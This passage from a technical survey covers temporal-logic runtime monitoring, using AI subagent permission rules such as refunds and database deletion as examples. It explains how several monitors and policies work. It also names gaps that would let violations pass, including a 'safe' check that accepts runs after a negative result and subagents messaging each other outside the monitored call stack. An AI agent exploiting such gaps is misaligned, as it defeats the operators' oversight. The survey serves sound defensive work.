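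If the formula is in the scope of G, a new count starts at every step, but each count is just the current running balance minus the balance when that count started. The monitor therefore needs to store only the current balance and the highest earlier balance at which a still-open count started.

The method is simple, but few ready-made tools support it. Aiba and colleagues found that parsers were the only tools ready for practical use on types 3 and 4. They tried three parser generators and libraries on their grammars for these types. Menhir and Antlr handled both, but Pyparsing did not.

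Satisfiability is hard because it involves all possible traces, including ones that record the run of an arbitrary program. So no tool can find every contradiction in a list of requirements that compare counts freely. Type 4 alone does not cause this problem, because combining it with any set of ordinary LTL rules on finite traces still gives a context-free language, and an algorithm can decide whether such a language is empty. The undecidability proofs require a second counter and zero tests in the middle of the run.

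Model checking for frequency LTL is undecidable as well, even on finite Kripke structures. Decker and colleagues show that for the frequency version of CTL, a branching-time logic, model checking takes at most exponential time, because each operator has its own path quantifier and so needs only one counter at a time. They also show that model checking for frequency LTL becomes decidable on flat structures, in which each state belongs to at most one simple loop.

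Most real systems are not flat, but one can search their flat parts. Decker and Pirogov consider runs that go through a limited sequence of loops, each repeated any number of times, and encode the search as a linear arithmetic problem for the solver z3. Any violation the search finds is real in the model, but if it finds none, a more complicated run may still violate the requirement. An engineer could apply this search to a model of the permission checks and queues around a neural network.

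### When a cap makes the property regular again

If the number of pending requests is limited, the count no longer needs to be unbounded. Suppose at most 1,000 requests may be pending. An automaton for type 4 then has 1,002 states, one for each count from 0 to 1,000 and one rejecting state. It cannot have fewer, because any two counts i < j need different states. After i more answers, a trace with i pending requests is complete, but a trace with j pending requests still has some open. The same number of states is enough for type 3.

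A cap on session length can have the same effect. If a session has at most 2,000 events, then once more than 1,000 requests are pending, too few events remain to answer them all, and the automaton can reject.

LTL can express the capped version of type 4 because the automaton is counter-free. If repeating a block of events returns the count to its starting value, the block must contain as many answers as requests, so reading it once also returns the count to that value. But the formula would be too deeply nested to use. It must accept 1,000 requests followed by 1,000 answers and reject 1,001 requests followed by 1,000 answers, which requires a nesting depth of at least 1,000 by Boker and colleagues' result on repeated blocks.

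The cap changes very little for the monitor, because the 1,002 states are the values of a small integer plus an error flag. It matters more for tools that list states explicitly, because two independent counts with the same cap give 1,001², or about a million, combinations. A monitor with counters stores two integers in that case.

The cap should also be a real limit of the system, such as the length at which a queue refuses further requests. If an engineer picks 1,000 only to make the automaton finite, 1,001 pending requests will trigger an alarm even if the system later answers every request.

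### Rewards that depend on a count

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from numerical rewards, a requirement can determine when the agent receives a reward. A reward machine is a finite automaton that reads the trace's labels and gives a reward at each transition. It can reward an agent for satisfying a type 1 property, but it can do so for type 3 only if the count is capped. An agent that receives the full reward for sending one answer to three requests has no incentive to send the other two answers.

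Counting reward automata add counters to this design, and pushdown reward machines add a stack, which is a list where items can be added or removed only at the top. Either can reward each answer to a pending request and penalise an answer when no request is pending.

The agent then also needs some information about the count, because the same observation can call for different actions depending on it. An agent that answers requests one at a time only needs to know whether any are pending, which the top of the stack shows. But an agent that must collect one parcel per order in a single trip needs the number itself. A learner that stores a separate value for every situation would then need an entry for each possible number.

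A network may not be able to keep such a count internally. Alsmann and colleagues cite a proof that state-space models with a fixed number of bits per value can recognise only regular languages, whatever their weights. For the agent that answers requests one at a time, the reward machine can keep the counter outside the network and pass the network one bit indicating whether the counter is zero.

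## Nested calls and returns

A subagent's permission to pay refunds should end when its call returns, but LTL cannot express this rule if subagents can spawn further subagents to any depth. Let `auth` mark a call that grants permission and `ret` mark a return. Under `G(refund → O auth)`, where O is "once", the permission never ends. Under `G(refund → (¬ret S auth))`, where S is "since", it ends at the next return in the log, which may belong to a deeper call.

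A monitor has to store the permission of every open call, because after each return the caller continues with the permission it had before. With n open calls, each with or without permission, there are 2ⁿ cases, and the monitor must distinguish all of them. If two cases differ at some call, the deeper calls can return and the agent started by that call can then pay a refund, which is legal in one case and a violation in the other. So no finite automaton can check the rule. The counters that were enough for request-response types 3 and 4 are not enough here. A counter that changes by at most one per event has at most 2n + 1 possible values after n events, so a fixed number of counters cannot distinguish 2ⁿ cases once n is large. A stack can, because it holds one entry for each open call, and each return removes the entry of the call it closes.

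If the software limits nesting to three levels, only 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 different stacks are possible, and a finite automaton is enough again.

The trace below has ten events. The main agent spawns subagent A with permission to pay refunds, and A spawns subagent B without that permission. The proposition `balanced` means that the accounts include every refund paid so far.

| Position | Event | Labels | Enclosing call |
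|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | main agent looks up the customer | balanced | – |
| 1 | main agent spawns A | call, auth, balanced | – |
| 2 | A pays a refund | refund | 1 |
| 3 | A spawns B | call | 1 |
| 4 | B pays a refund | refund | 3 |
| 5 | B returns | ret | 1 |
| 6 | A books both refunds | book, balanced | 1 |
| 7 | A returns | ret, balanced | – |
| 8 | main agent pays a refund | refund | – |
| 9 | main agent books it | book, balanced | – |

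### Nested words and visibly pushdown automata

Alur, Arenas and colleagues (2008), in *First-Order and Temporal Logics for Nested Words*, define a nested word as a trace in which some positions are calls and some are returns, together with a matching relation μ between them. The relation must meet three conditions:

- μ links calls only to later returns;
- no position has more than one partner;
- if a call comes before a return, at least one of the two has its partner somewhere from the call to the return.

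The last condition prevents links from crossing. A call without a matching return is pending, for example when the log ends while a subagent is still running. In the example, μ links 1 to 7 and 3 to 5, and no call is pending.

A pushdown automaton is a finite automaton with a stack. In general, its transition rules determine when it pushes and pops, so two automata reading the same trace can have stacks of different heights. In a visibly pushdown automaton, the type of event determines whether it pushes or pops. *Visibly Recursive Automata* (Dubrulle, Bruyère and colleagues, 2026) describes the automaton as pushing a symbol at every call, popping one at every return, and leaving the stack unchanged at all other events.

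For the refund rule, such an automaton needs one bit of state and an error flag. At a call, it pushes the current bit onto the stack, then sets the bit to 1 if the call grants permission and to 0 otherwise. At a return, it pops the old bit and restores it. A refund while the bit is 0 is a violation. On the example trace, the bit becomes 1 at position 1 and 0 at position 3, so the automaton reports B's refund at position 4 as a violation.

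A company may instead want A's permission to cover the subagents that A spawns. The automaton then leaves the bit at 1 when an authorised agent makes a call. B's refund is now legal, and the first violation is the main agent's refund at position 8, because A's return has reset the bit to 0, its value before position 1. A counter would also work for this rule, because the monitor only has to track how many calls opened since the outermost grant have not yet returned.

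Fixing in advance which events push and which pop gives closure under several operations, including intersection, under which context-free languages are not closed. For example, the set of traces with n a's, then n b's, then any number of c's is context-free, and so is the set with any number of a's, then n b's, then n c's. Their intersection, the traces with equal numbers of all three, is not. An automaton for the first set pushes at a and pops at b, whereas one for the second pushes at b and pops at c. Requiring both to treat b in the same way rules out this conflict. Two visibly pushdown automata that agree on which events are calls and returns always have stacks of equal height, so a single automaton can simulate both by storing pairs of states and pairs of stack symbols.

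Visibly pushdown languages are closed under complement because every visibly pushdown automaton has a deterministic equivalent, and swapping that automaton's accepting and rejecting states gives the complement. Some general pushdown automata have no deterministic equivalent. The deterministic version of a visibly pushdown automaton has to pair each state the original could have been in when the current call opened with each state it could have reached from there by now. It stores sets of these pairs, so an automaton of size n can grow to size 2^O(n²).

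Together these operations make inclusion decidable. Policy A₂ allows every trace that policy A₁ allows exactly when no trace satisfies both A₁ and the complement of A₂. A company that rewrites its permission rules can therefore check that the new rules allow nothing the old ones forbade. For general pushdown automata, no algorithm can decide even whether a single automaton accepts every trace. For visibly pushdown automata, Dubrulle and colleagues give the running time of the inclusion test as O(|A₁|³) · 2^O(|A₂|²). They propose using a set of ordinary finite automata that call one another. This format is equally expressive on traces without pending calls or returns, and it reduces the running time to O(|A₁|) · 2^O(|A₂|). One could then write a separate small automaton for each kind of subagent.

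### CaRet

Rajeev Alur, Kousha Etessami and P. Madhusudan introduced the temporal logic CaRet in 2004 to express requirements on calls and returns. It has three ways of moving from one event to another:

- `X φ` holds if φ holds at the next event;
- `X_ret φ` holds at a call if the call has a matching return and φ holds there;
- `X_caller φ` holds if φ holds at the enclosing call, which is the latest earlier call whose matching return is still to come.

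"Until" and "since" can follow different paths in the same way. A linear path visits every event. An abstract path jumps from each call to its return and stops before the current agent's return, so it visits only events at one level of nesting. A call path goes from an event to its enclosing call, then to that call's enclosing call, and so on, which amounts to reading the stack. Below, `O_caller φ` means that φ holds at the current event or at some call on its call path.

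Consider first a precondition and a postcondition for one call. If the accounts are balanced when an agent spawns a subagent, they must be balanced again when that subagent returns:

`G((call ∧ balanced) → X_ret balanced)`

The precondition holds only at position 1. The matching return is at position 7, where the accounts are balanced, so the formula is true. The formula requires nothing for B's call at position 3 because A's refund has not yet been recorded. An LTL formula about the next return after position 1 would check position 5 and give a false alarm, and one about some later return would be satisfied by a balanced return from an unrelated subagent.

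If A never returned, `X_ret balanced` would be false at position 1. The formula `¬X_ret ¬balanced` requires only that the accounts are balanced if A returns. Pucella, in *The Finite and the Infinite in Temporal Logic*, draws the same distinction for "next" at the end of a finite trace, where a weak "next" is true for every formula and a strong one is false. The distinction matters even for programs that run forever, because some CaRet operators work on the finite stretch of trace that belongs to one call.

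The other example is "no refund unless some caller on the stack was authorised":

`G(refund → O_caller auth)`

At position 2 the enclosing call is 1, which has the label `auth`. At position 4 the call path goes to 3, which lacks the label, and then to 1, which has it. At position 8 no call is open, so the formula is false on this trace. The LTL formula `G(refund → O auth)` is true on it, because the grant at position 1 is in the past at every later position. The stricter rule `G(refund → X_caller auth)`, under which B needs its own permission, already fails at position 4. To choose between the stricter rule and the first one, the company has to decide whether a subagent may pass its authority on.

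In model checking, the model is a recursive state machine, a set of finite-state machines that can call one another to any depth. Alur and colleagues note that the standard algorithms for checking LTL on such machines extend to CaRet with essentially the same complexity. For an agent, such a machine could model the program around the network.

### What NWTL and POTL add

CaRet seems unable to express some natural requirements. Suppose that the agent that pays a refund, or any subagent working under it, must book the refund before the paying agent returns. On the example trace, A's refund at position 2 meets this requirement, because A books it at position 6 and returns at 7. B's refund at position 4 does not, because B returns before the booking at position 6. An abstract path includes the paying agent's own bookings but skips everything its subagents do. A linear path includes the subagents'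 bookings too, but it continues past the paying agent's return. The booking may also be any number of levels down, so one cannot simply list the cases. Alur and colleagues believed that CaRet cannot express such requirements, but found this difficult to prove.

First-order logic can express this one:

`∀x ∀c ∀r ((refund(x) ∧ μ(c, r) ∧ c < x < r) → ∃y (book(y) ∧ x < y < r))`

For every refund x inside a call c with return r, a booking y must occur between x and r. The innermost call containing x returns first, so its return is the earliest deadline. A temporal logic for nested words is expressively complete if it can express everything that first-order logic can express using the order of positions, their labels and the matching relation μ.

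Nested word temporal logic (NWTL), which Alur and colleagues introduced, is complete in this sense. Its "until" and "since" follow summary paths. A summary path is the shortest path between two events that uses steps to the next event and jumps from a call to its return. From position 0 to position 8 it runs 0, 1, 7, 8, but from 0 to 4 it runs through every event, because jumping over A's call would skip position 4. Satisfiability and model checking for NWTL are both EXPTIME-complete, and model checking takes time polynomial in the size of the model and exponential only in the size of the formula. Variants of CaRet also become complete when given an operator that evaluates a formula inside a part of the trace, such as a single call. These logics can be more concise than NWTL, but their satisfiability and model checking are 2EXPTIME-complete.

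Like LTL, NWTL still cannot express even(p), although a visibly pushdown automaton can check it.

In a nested word, each return also closes only one call. If A times out while B is still running, the software may stop both and record only the end of A. The matching rules then pair this event with B's call, which is the latest open one, and A's call stays open with its permission. Michele Chiari, Dino Mandrioli and Matteo Pradella designed precedence-oriented temporal logic (POTL) for programs with exceptions, where one event can end many calls. A fixed table of precedences between event types determines the nesting, much as the precedence of multiplication over addition determines the brackets in an arithmetic expression. POTL is expressively complete for first-order logic on these richer structures, and model checking still takes exponential time in the length of the formula. A simpler remedy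 for a monitor is for the software to record a separate return for each subagent it stops.

### Monitoring call trees in microservices

Microservices are small programs that together make up an application and call each other over a network. One user request can set off a tree of calls. In *SafeTree*, Grewal, Godfrey and Hsu (2025) present a language for policies on such trees and a compiler that turns each policy into a deterministic visibly pushdown automaton. In their hospital example, the service that orders a medical test may call the external laboratory only after it has called a service that removes personal details.

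The monitor runs in proxies, one per service, with no central component. Each proxy is a separate program that handles its service's network traffic. When a request arrives, the proxy reads the automaton's current state from a header of the request, makes the transition for a call and writes the new state back to the header. It keeps the pushed stack symbol in its own memory and pops it when the response passes back through. The stack is therefore spread over the proxies of the open calls, and only the state is sent between services. The services only have to copy the header from each incoming request to the requests they send out, which many already do for debugging.

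Grewal and colleagues tested nine policies on a small hospital application and three on a hotel reservation application. The state never took up more than six bits, and monitoring added between 0.2 and 1.1 milliseconds to an average request. On artificial call trees with 3 to 1,365 calls, the delay grew linearly, by an average of 0.082 milliseconds per call. To enforce several policies, SafeTree runs their automata side by side, because a single automaton for their intersection could be very large. Four copies of one policy took 0.68 milliseconds, compared with 0.28 for one copy.

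The prototype only logs violations, after the whole tree of calls has finished. Some violations are certain earlier, so the authors expect that a proxy could block the offending request. The policies also cannot inspect the data in a call. For example, the hospital policy ensures that the service for removing personal details ran, but the records sent to the laboratory may still be the originals.

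### Subagents that run in parallel

SafeTree assumes that a caller waits for each call to return before it makes the next one. An agent that starts several subagents at once breaks this assumption. Suppose the main agent spawns A with permission to pay refunds and, while A is working, spawns B without that permission. In the log, B's call comes between A's call and A's return, so a monitor with one stack treats B as a subagent of A. Under the generous rule, the monitor lets B pay refunds, although no caller of B was authorised.

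*SafePar* (Grewal, Godfrey and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to parallel calls. Its main example is an administration console that can permanently delete a production database. The `delete` service must first call `log` to record the request, then ask several reviewers at the same time. At least two reviews must lead to an approval. In one valid run with three reviewers, the first two call `approve` and the third returns without calling it.

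Events from different reviews can interleave. For example, the log may contain the calls to review 1, approve 1, review 2 and approve 2, followed by the return of approve 1. With a single stack, approve 2 is on top at that point, so the automaton pairs the return with the wrong call. The next event is the return of approve 2, but review 2 is now on top, so the automaton would report badly nested calls even though the run is correct.

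A series-parallel nested word avoids this by giving each branch its own nested word. A `fork` event opens the parallel block, a `join` event closes it once every branch has finished, and no order exists between events in different branches. All interleavings of the valid run above are therefore the same object. With `⟨x` for a call to x and `x⟩` for its return, the policy is

`⟨delete ⟨log log⟩ ∥(⟨review ⟨approve approve⟩ review⟩ ≥ 2) delete⟩`

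where `∥(… ≥ 2)` means that at least two branches of a parallel block match the pattern. Other branches need not match it.

The automaton handles `delete` and `log` in the usual way. At the fork it saves its state and starts one copy of itself per branch, each with an empty stack. The copies for the first two reviewers read a call to `approve` inside `review` and end in an accepting state for the pattern, while the third copy does not. At the join the automaton uses only the number of copies that ended in each state. Two copies matched, so it continues and accepts when `delete` returns. With a single approval it would reject. It only has to count to two, because under this policy more than two approvals have the same effect as two.

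The policy is weaker than its purpose requires in two respects. SafePar does not examine the parameters of calls, so two approvals may come from the same person. The trace also contains no separate event for the erasure, so the policy guarantees only that the approvals came before `delete` returned. The service might have erased the database before it requested any approval. Another policy avoids this problem by having a console query several authorisation servers before calling a separate service, `run`, which carries out the operation.

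Grewal and colleagues again evaluated their prototype on a hospital and a hotel application. None of the 16 measured cases is named as the deletion policy. A policy that requires a minimum number of approvals added 0.35 milliseconds per request, and the largest delay in the table is 1.26 milliseconds. The state fit into five bits. The delay stayed below 10 milliseconds for a tree of about 100 calls. Parallel calls added less delay than sequential ones, 0.035 against 0.078 milliseconds per call, because the proxies of different branches work at the same time. This prototype, too, logs violations without blocking them.

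One SafePar policy lets an AI agent make up to a fixed number of parallel calls to `plan`, and only then start parallel calls to `execute`. Within `execute`, every `run` must follow a call to `safe`, which checks the intended action. The policy is presented as preventing unsafe actions, but as stated it requires only that the check take place, so it would also accept a `run` after a negative result. The SafePar authorisation policy avoids this by using a different return symbol for a positive answer. The measurements include a policy called "Agent-phase", with a delay of 0.73 milliseconds, but it ran on the hospital application, not on a language-model agent.

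### Recording which event caused which

To split a trace into branches, a monitor needs a record of which agent each event belongs to. The order of events is not enough, because a log with the entries "spawn A", "spawn B", "refund" is the same whether A or B issued the refund. *Causal-Temporal Event Graphs* (Foldvik, 2026) gives a formal model of agent traces that records the missing information. A causal-temporal event graph is a tree in which every event except the root has exactly one parent, its cause. Each event also has a type and a timestamp, and a cause must come strictly before its effects. A database can store the graph with one row per event and a column for the parent.

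Two operations build these trees. An agent can attach new events below an existing one, or it can call a subagent, wait for it to finish its tree, and attach that whole tree below the call event. Foldvik proves that any sequence of these operations, with subagents nested to any depth, gives a valid tree, provided that each call happens before the root event of the subagent's tree. The agents need no central coordinator, and if a run crashes, the part built so far is still valid.

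A monitor could check `G(refund → O_caller auth)` on such a tree by following the parents upwards from each refund and looking for an authorised call. Whether this works depends on where the software attaches events. If it attaches the main agent's next action below something that A did, the search finds A's permission even though A has already returned. Foldvik leaves the choice of parents to the application. In the model, the parent agent also adds a subagent's events only after the subagent has finished or failed, which is too late to stop a refund. Since each event has a single parent, the tree cannot record that a deletion depended on two approvals, a dependency that SafePar's join is meant to express.

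Foldvik's model is meant for systems built on language models, but the paper contains only definitions and proofs, with no monitor or experiment. Alur and colleagues developed their logics for procedural programs. Programmers have used visibly pushdown automata to validate XML and JSON documents, and SafeTree and SafePar ran on ordinary microservices. None of these works reports a test on a language-model agent.

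The measured delays of a few milliseconds are unlikely to be an obstacle, since one call to a large language model usually takes far longer. The structure of the calls may be an obstacle, however. Subagents that run inside one program do not send their calls through separate proxies, so the program itself would have to record calls, returns, forks and joins. SafePar also requires every branch to finish before the caller continues, and it leaves callbacks and message queues to future work. Foldvik likewise leaves open how to treat agents that send messages directly to each other. If B can ask another subagent for a refund without calling it, the request does not appear on the stack.

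## First-order temporal logic with time bounds

The monitors for call trees do not check the values inside a call, so they cannot distinguish an approval for order 17 from an approval for order 52. The fourth of the six requirements depends on this distinction, because a refund needs an approval for the same order. A realistic version also requires the approval to be for at least the refunded amount and to have been given within the last 24 hours.

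No finite list of propositions can express this rule. Suppose there are n propositions and the labelling function determines each event's label from that event alone. There are then at most 2ⁿ labels, so among 2ⁿ + 1 orders there must be two, o and o′, for which an approval of 40 euros gets the same label. Consider two traces, each with an hour between the events:

- approve(o, 40), refund(o, 40)
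- approve(o′, 40), refund(o, 40)

The first satisfies the rule and the second violates it, but their labels are identical, so every formula of LTL, CTL or any other logic built on these labels has the same truth value on both. Amounts cause the same problem even with a single order. Some two amounts a < b must share a label for approvals, so every formula has the same truth value whether refund(17, b) follows an approval of b or only of a.

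A logging program with a memory could get around this, as it did for the position clock. It could add a proposition `covered` to every refund that has a valid approval, which would shorten the rule to `G(refund → covered)`. But the actual rule would then be in the program's code. The program would also need unbounded memory, because any number of orders can have an approval at once.

### Predicates, quantifiers and intervals

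Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) can state the rule directly. "First-order" refers to quantifiers over data values, and "metric" to time bounds on the temporal operators:

`G ∀o ∀a (refund(o, a) → ∃b (a ≤ b ∧ O[0,24] approve(o, b)))`

Every refund of an amount a on an order o requires an approval for o that is at most 24 hours old and covers an amount b of at least a.

*Runtime Monitoring of Metric First-order Temporal Properties* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2008) defines a trace for this logic as a sequence of small databases. Position i has a timestamp τᵢ and, for each predicate, a table of the values for which the predicate holds there. At the event `approve(17, 40)`, the table for `approve` has the single row (17, 40) and the table for `refund` is empty. Timestamps never decrease. Several positions may share one, but the timestamp must eventually increase. All values come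 from one fixed set, which can be infinite.

Whether a formula holds at position i also depends on a valuation v, which gives each variable a value:

- `r(x, y)` holds at i when (v(x), v(y)) is a row of r's table at i;
- `x = y` and `x < y` compare the two values;
- `∃x φ` holds at i when φ holds there for at least one value of x;
- `φ S[c,d] ψ` holds at i when ψ holds at some position j ≤ i, the difference τᵢ − τⱼ lies between c and d, and φ holds at every position after j up to and including i;
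- `φ U[c,d] ψ` holds at i when ψ holds at some position j ≥ i, the difference τⱼ − τᵢ lies between c and d, and φ holds at every position from i up to, but not including, j.

"Not" and "and" work as in LTL. "Next" and "previous" also take an interval, which limits the time between the current position and the neighbouring one. The other operators are abbreviations: `∀x φ` is `¬∃x ¬φ`, `O[c,d] φ` is `true S[c,d] φ`, and `F[c,d] φ` is `true U[c,d] φ`. A temporal operator without an interval has no time limit.

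A valuation stays fixed as the formula is evaluated along the trace, so o means the same order in `refund(o, a)` and `approve(o, b)`, even if the events are many hours apart.

"Since" is useful when something can cancel an approval. If a manager can revoke all approvals for an order, the rule becomes

`G ∀o ∀a (refund(o, a) → ∃b (a ≤ b ∧ (¬revoke(o) S[0,24] approve(o, b))))`

### One table for each subformula

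The monitoring method extends earlier work by Jan Chomicki on integrity constraints in databases. It searches for violations, so it starts from the negation of the rule:

`refund(o, a) ∧ ¬∃b (a ≤ b ∧ (¬revoke(o) S[0,24] approve(o, b)))`

Without the outer quantifiers, o and a are free. Any pair of values that satisfies this formula at a position is a violation there, and the monitor can print the pair.

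For each temporal subformula the monitor keeps a table of the values that currently satisfy it. Here there is only one, the part with S. Each row contains an order, an approved amount and the age of the approval in hours. At every event, the monitor

1. adds the time since the previous event to all ages,
2. deletes the rows that are more than 24 hours old and the rows for any order that the event revokes,
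3. adds a row of age 0 for each approval in the event.

If the interval were [1,24], a new row would already be in the table but would count only from the age of one hour.

The rest of the formula is an ordinary database query. For each refund in the current event, the monitor looks for a row with the same order and an amount at least as high. If there is none, it reports the refund.

| Position | Hour | Event | Rows after the update (order, amount, age) | Violations |
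|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | approve(17, 40) | (17, 40, 0) | – |
| 1 | 6 | approve(52, 90) | (17, 40, 6), (52, 90, 0) | – |
| 2 | 10 | refund(17, 30) | (17, 40, 10), (52, 90, 4) | – |
| 3 | 20 | revoke(52) | (17, 40, 20) | – |
| 4 | 26 | refund(52, 60) | none | (52, 60) |

At position 2, the row (17, 40, 10) covers the refund of 30. At position 3, the revocation deletes the row for order 52. At position 4, the approval for order 17 is 26 hours old, so its row is deleted too, and no row covers the refund on order 52. Under the first version of the rule, which ignores revocations, the row (52, 90, 20) would remain and the refund would be legal. The LTL formula `G(refund → O approve)` also accepts this log.

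The output (52, 60) does not show whether the approval was missing, too small, too old or revoked. Lima, Huerta y Munive and Traytel address this in *Explainable Online Monitoring of Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* by attaching to each result a proof tree that shows why the formula holds for those values.

Rules with a deadline, such as `G ∀c (complaint(c) → F[0,2] handover(c))`, force the monitor to wait. Basin and colleagues apply the rule that every input must appear as an output less than six time units later to a log of seven events. Input 3 arrives at time 6 and never appears as an output. The next events have the timestamps 7, 9 and 13, so the monitor cannot establish until 13 that the output missed its deadline. The method requires every future operator to have a finite upper bound, because with a plain `F handover(c)` the monitor might wait forever.

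### When a table would be infinite

The tables have to be finite, and negation can make them infinite. Only finitely many pairs satisfy `approve(o, b)` at a given position, so infinitely many satisfy `¬approve(o, b)`. The table for `refund(o, a) ∧ ¬approve(o, a)` stays finite because the monitor starts with the finitely many pairs that satisfy `refund(o, a)` and removes those that also satisfy `approve(o, a)`.

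Comparisons can cause the same trouble, and they do so in the refund rule. Take the part `∃b (a ≤ b ∧ …)` on its own. If order 52 has an approval of 90 euros, then 90 satisfies it as a value of a, but so do 89, 88.5 and −1,000. The calculation by hand avoided this by starting from the amount of an actual refund. The formula can do the same if we copy the refund inside:

`refund(o, a) ∧ ¬∃b (refund(o, a) ∧ a ≤ b ∧ (¬revoke(o) S[0,24] approve(o, b)))`

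This is equivalent to the original, and every intermediate table is finite.

In database theory, a formula is safe-range if its syntax guarantees that each variable takes only finitely many values. MonPoly, a tool that implements the table method, checks for such guarantees before it starts. *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) states that a negated subformula with free variables may appear only in `φ ∧ ¬ψ` or on the left of "since" or "until", where the other part supplies the values. A disjunction such as `refund(o, a) ∨ complaint(c)` also fails to limit its variables, because a single refund makes it true for every possible c.

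A syntactic check rejects some harmless formulas. Take `p(x) ∧ O[0,d] ¬q(x)`, which holds for the values that are in p now and were outside q at some recent point. The result is finite because p is, but the table for the second half is not. Basin and colleagues rewrite it as

`p(x) ∧ O[0,d] (¬q(x) ∧ F[0,d] p(x))`

The two formulas are equivalent because x is in p now, and "now" is at most d after the recent point in question. The added condition keeps only values that enter p within d after that point. It also introduces a future operator, so the monitor may have to delay its verdict.

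Sometimes a rejected formula was also ambiguous. One MonPoly example is the policy that a manager must approve every published report within six days. The formula `publish(r) → F[0,6] approve(m, r)` leaves m free, so if nobody approves a report, every possible m counts as a separate violation. The MonPoly paper puts `∀m` in front, which, read literally, requires an approval from every manager. The version it finally gives the tool, `publish(r) ∧ ¬F[0,6] ∃m approve(m, r)`, matches the English policy because it looks for reports that no manager approved in time.

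Storing finite automata instead of tables removes the restrictions on negation and quantifiers. The set of all numbers except 17 is infinite, but a small automaton that reads digits can recognise it. Basin and colleagues develop their method for such automata first and treat finite tables as a special case. MonPoly uses only finite tables because automata are considerably slower.

### How much the monitor has to remember

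For the refund rule, the table never holds more rows than there were approvals in the last 24 hours. If the company issues 5,000 approvals a day, about 5,000 rows are enough, however long the monitor has run.

For formulas that keep all tables finite, the general bound in the 2008 paper is that the total number of stored rows is at most a polynomial in the number of different data values that have appeared so far. The polynomial's degree is the largest number of columns in any table. The length of the log affects the bound only through new data values, so a system with a fixed set of 1,000 customers and no other data stays within a fixed limit. If new order numbers keep arriving, the limit grows with them, and only the time bounds in the formula keep the table small.

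Without the 24-hour limit, the monitor for the refund rule must store every approved order that nobody has revoked, because any of them might still be refunded. It can save some space by keeping only the highest approved amount for each order. In *From propositional to first-order monitoring*, Bauer, Küster and Vegliach (2013) set out to build monitors that do not grow with the length of the trace, but they too discuss formulas for which no method can avoid this growth.

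The polynomial bound also requires a limit on how many consecutive positions can share a timestamp. A deadline passes only when the clock advances. If a log records whole seconds and 10,000 events fall within one second, a monitor for a deadline rule may have to keep intermediate results for all of them until the next second begins. Finer timestamps reduce this problem.

### MonPoly, VeriMon, DejaVu and monitoring modulo theories

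The engines differ mainly in how they represent the values that satisfy a subformula.

| Engine | Representation | Logic | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonPoly | finite tables | MFOTL with sums, counts and averages | guarded negation, bounded future |
| VeriMon | finite tables | MFOTL, with recursive definitions over the past | guarded negation, bounded future |
| DejaVu | binary decision diagrams | first-order logic with past operators | no future operators |
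| Monitoring modulo theories | one symbolic monitor per valuation, stored together | a linear temporal logic combined with a first-order theory | no built-in time bounds |

MonPoly can compute sums, so a rule can limit totals. The refund rule lets a single approval of 40 euros cover any number of 40-euro refunds within the day. A rule limiting the sum of all refunds on an order would prevent this. Basin and colleagues give a similar example in which no user may withdraw more than 10,000 dollars in 30 days. In their log, Alice withdraws 6,000 on day 10 and again on day 30, and MonPoly reports her with a total of 12,000. Charlie withdraws 2,000 on day 20 and 9,000 on day 60, which is legal because the dates are more than 30 days apart.

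The formula for this policy has to include the position of each withdrawal. Tables are sets, so without it Alice's two withdrawals would become one row, the sum would be 6,000, and the monitor would miss the violation. Two identical withdrawals in the same log entry would still become one row unless each had its own transaction number.

An error in a monitor can hide violations just as an error in a formula can. In *A Formally Verified Monitor for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, Schneider, Basin and colleagues therefore proved their monitor, VeriMon, correct in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL and extracted a running program from the formalisation. They also used VeriMon for differential testing, in which they ran several monitors on the same inputs and found discrepancies between the results. The proof covers the step from formula and log to verdict. People still have to check that the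 log is complete and that the formula expresses what the company wanted.

A later version of VeriMon adds recursive definitions, which standard MFOTL lacks. They are useful for chains of unknown length, for example when an employee may approve refunds because a colleague delegated that right after receiving it from another colleague, and so on. *SoK* (2026), a survey of temporal reasoning in intrusion detection, treats it as an open question whether realistic attack patterns require such recursion and whether monitors have the computing resources to handle it.

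DejaVu gives every new value a number, written in binary. A set of values is then a set of bit patterns, which a binary decision diagram stores as a graph that tests one bit at a time and shares repeated parts. One pattern stands for all values that have not appeared yet. The set "every order without an approval" therefore has a finite representation, and negation needs no guard. However, the values are numbered by order of appearance, not by size, so the numbers cannot be used to evaluate `a ≤ b`. One solution is to do the arithmetic in ordinary code. *Embedding Monitoring of First-Order Temporal Logic in a Programming Language* describes PyDejaVu, a variant that combines such code with a temporal formula.

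Decker, Leucker and Thoma, in *Monitoring Modulo Theories*, separate time from data. In their example, while process p has locked resource r, no other process may access r:

`∀p ∀r G(lock(p, r) → (∀p′ ≠ p: ¬access(p′, r)) U unlock(p, r))`

They treat the three data formulas as propositions χ₁, χ₂ and χ₃ and build an ordinary LTL monitor for `G(χ₁ → χ₂ U χ₃)`. Every pair (p, r) gets its own copy of this monitor. Suppose that at some step process 1 locks resource 2, process 10 locks resource 7, and nothing else happens. The copy for (1, 2) then reads the label {χ₁, χ₂}, while the copy for (2, 2) reads only {χ₂}. There are infinitely many pairs, but almost all copies are in the same state, and a tree-like data structure stores them together. An SMT solver handles the reasoning about values. It is a program that determines whether formulas over numbers, arrays and other data can be true.

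The temporal part can be the linear mu-calculus or CaRet instead of LTL, so one could combine data with periodic requirements or with nested calls. This makes the approach slower, and one has to express real-time limits through the data, for example by comparing stored clock readings.

All these tools check an existing trace. A more capable monitor would report a violation as soon as no continuation can satisfy the formula. Suppose one rule demands a refund within two hours of every complaint and another forbids all refunds on weekends. A complaint on Saturday morning makes a violation certain, but a monitor of MonPoly's kind reports nothing until two hours have passed or someone issues a refund. Detecting the violation earlier requires solving a satisfiability problem, which is undecidable in general for first-order temporal logic. As Ferreira, Policarpo and colleagues note in *First-Order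 Linear Temporal Logic for Testing Distributed Protocols*, checking a finished log avoids this difficulty because the variables only need to range over the values in the log.

### Monitoring at Google

The largest case study in the MonPoly paper used two years of Google logs, with over 26 billion events and 0.4 terabytes of data. The logs were too large for one monitor, so the researchers split them into slices and ran a separate copy of MonPoly on each. An earlier study, using phone data that Nokia had collected from volunteers, involved about a hundredth as many events.

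The tool paper gives no running time for either study. The log's 26 billion events over two years come to about 410 per second, so a monitor checking them live would have to process at least that many on average, and more at busy times. The Google study worked on stored files, so it did not have to keep up with this rate.

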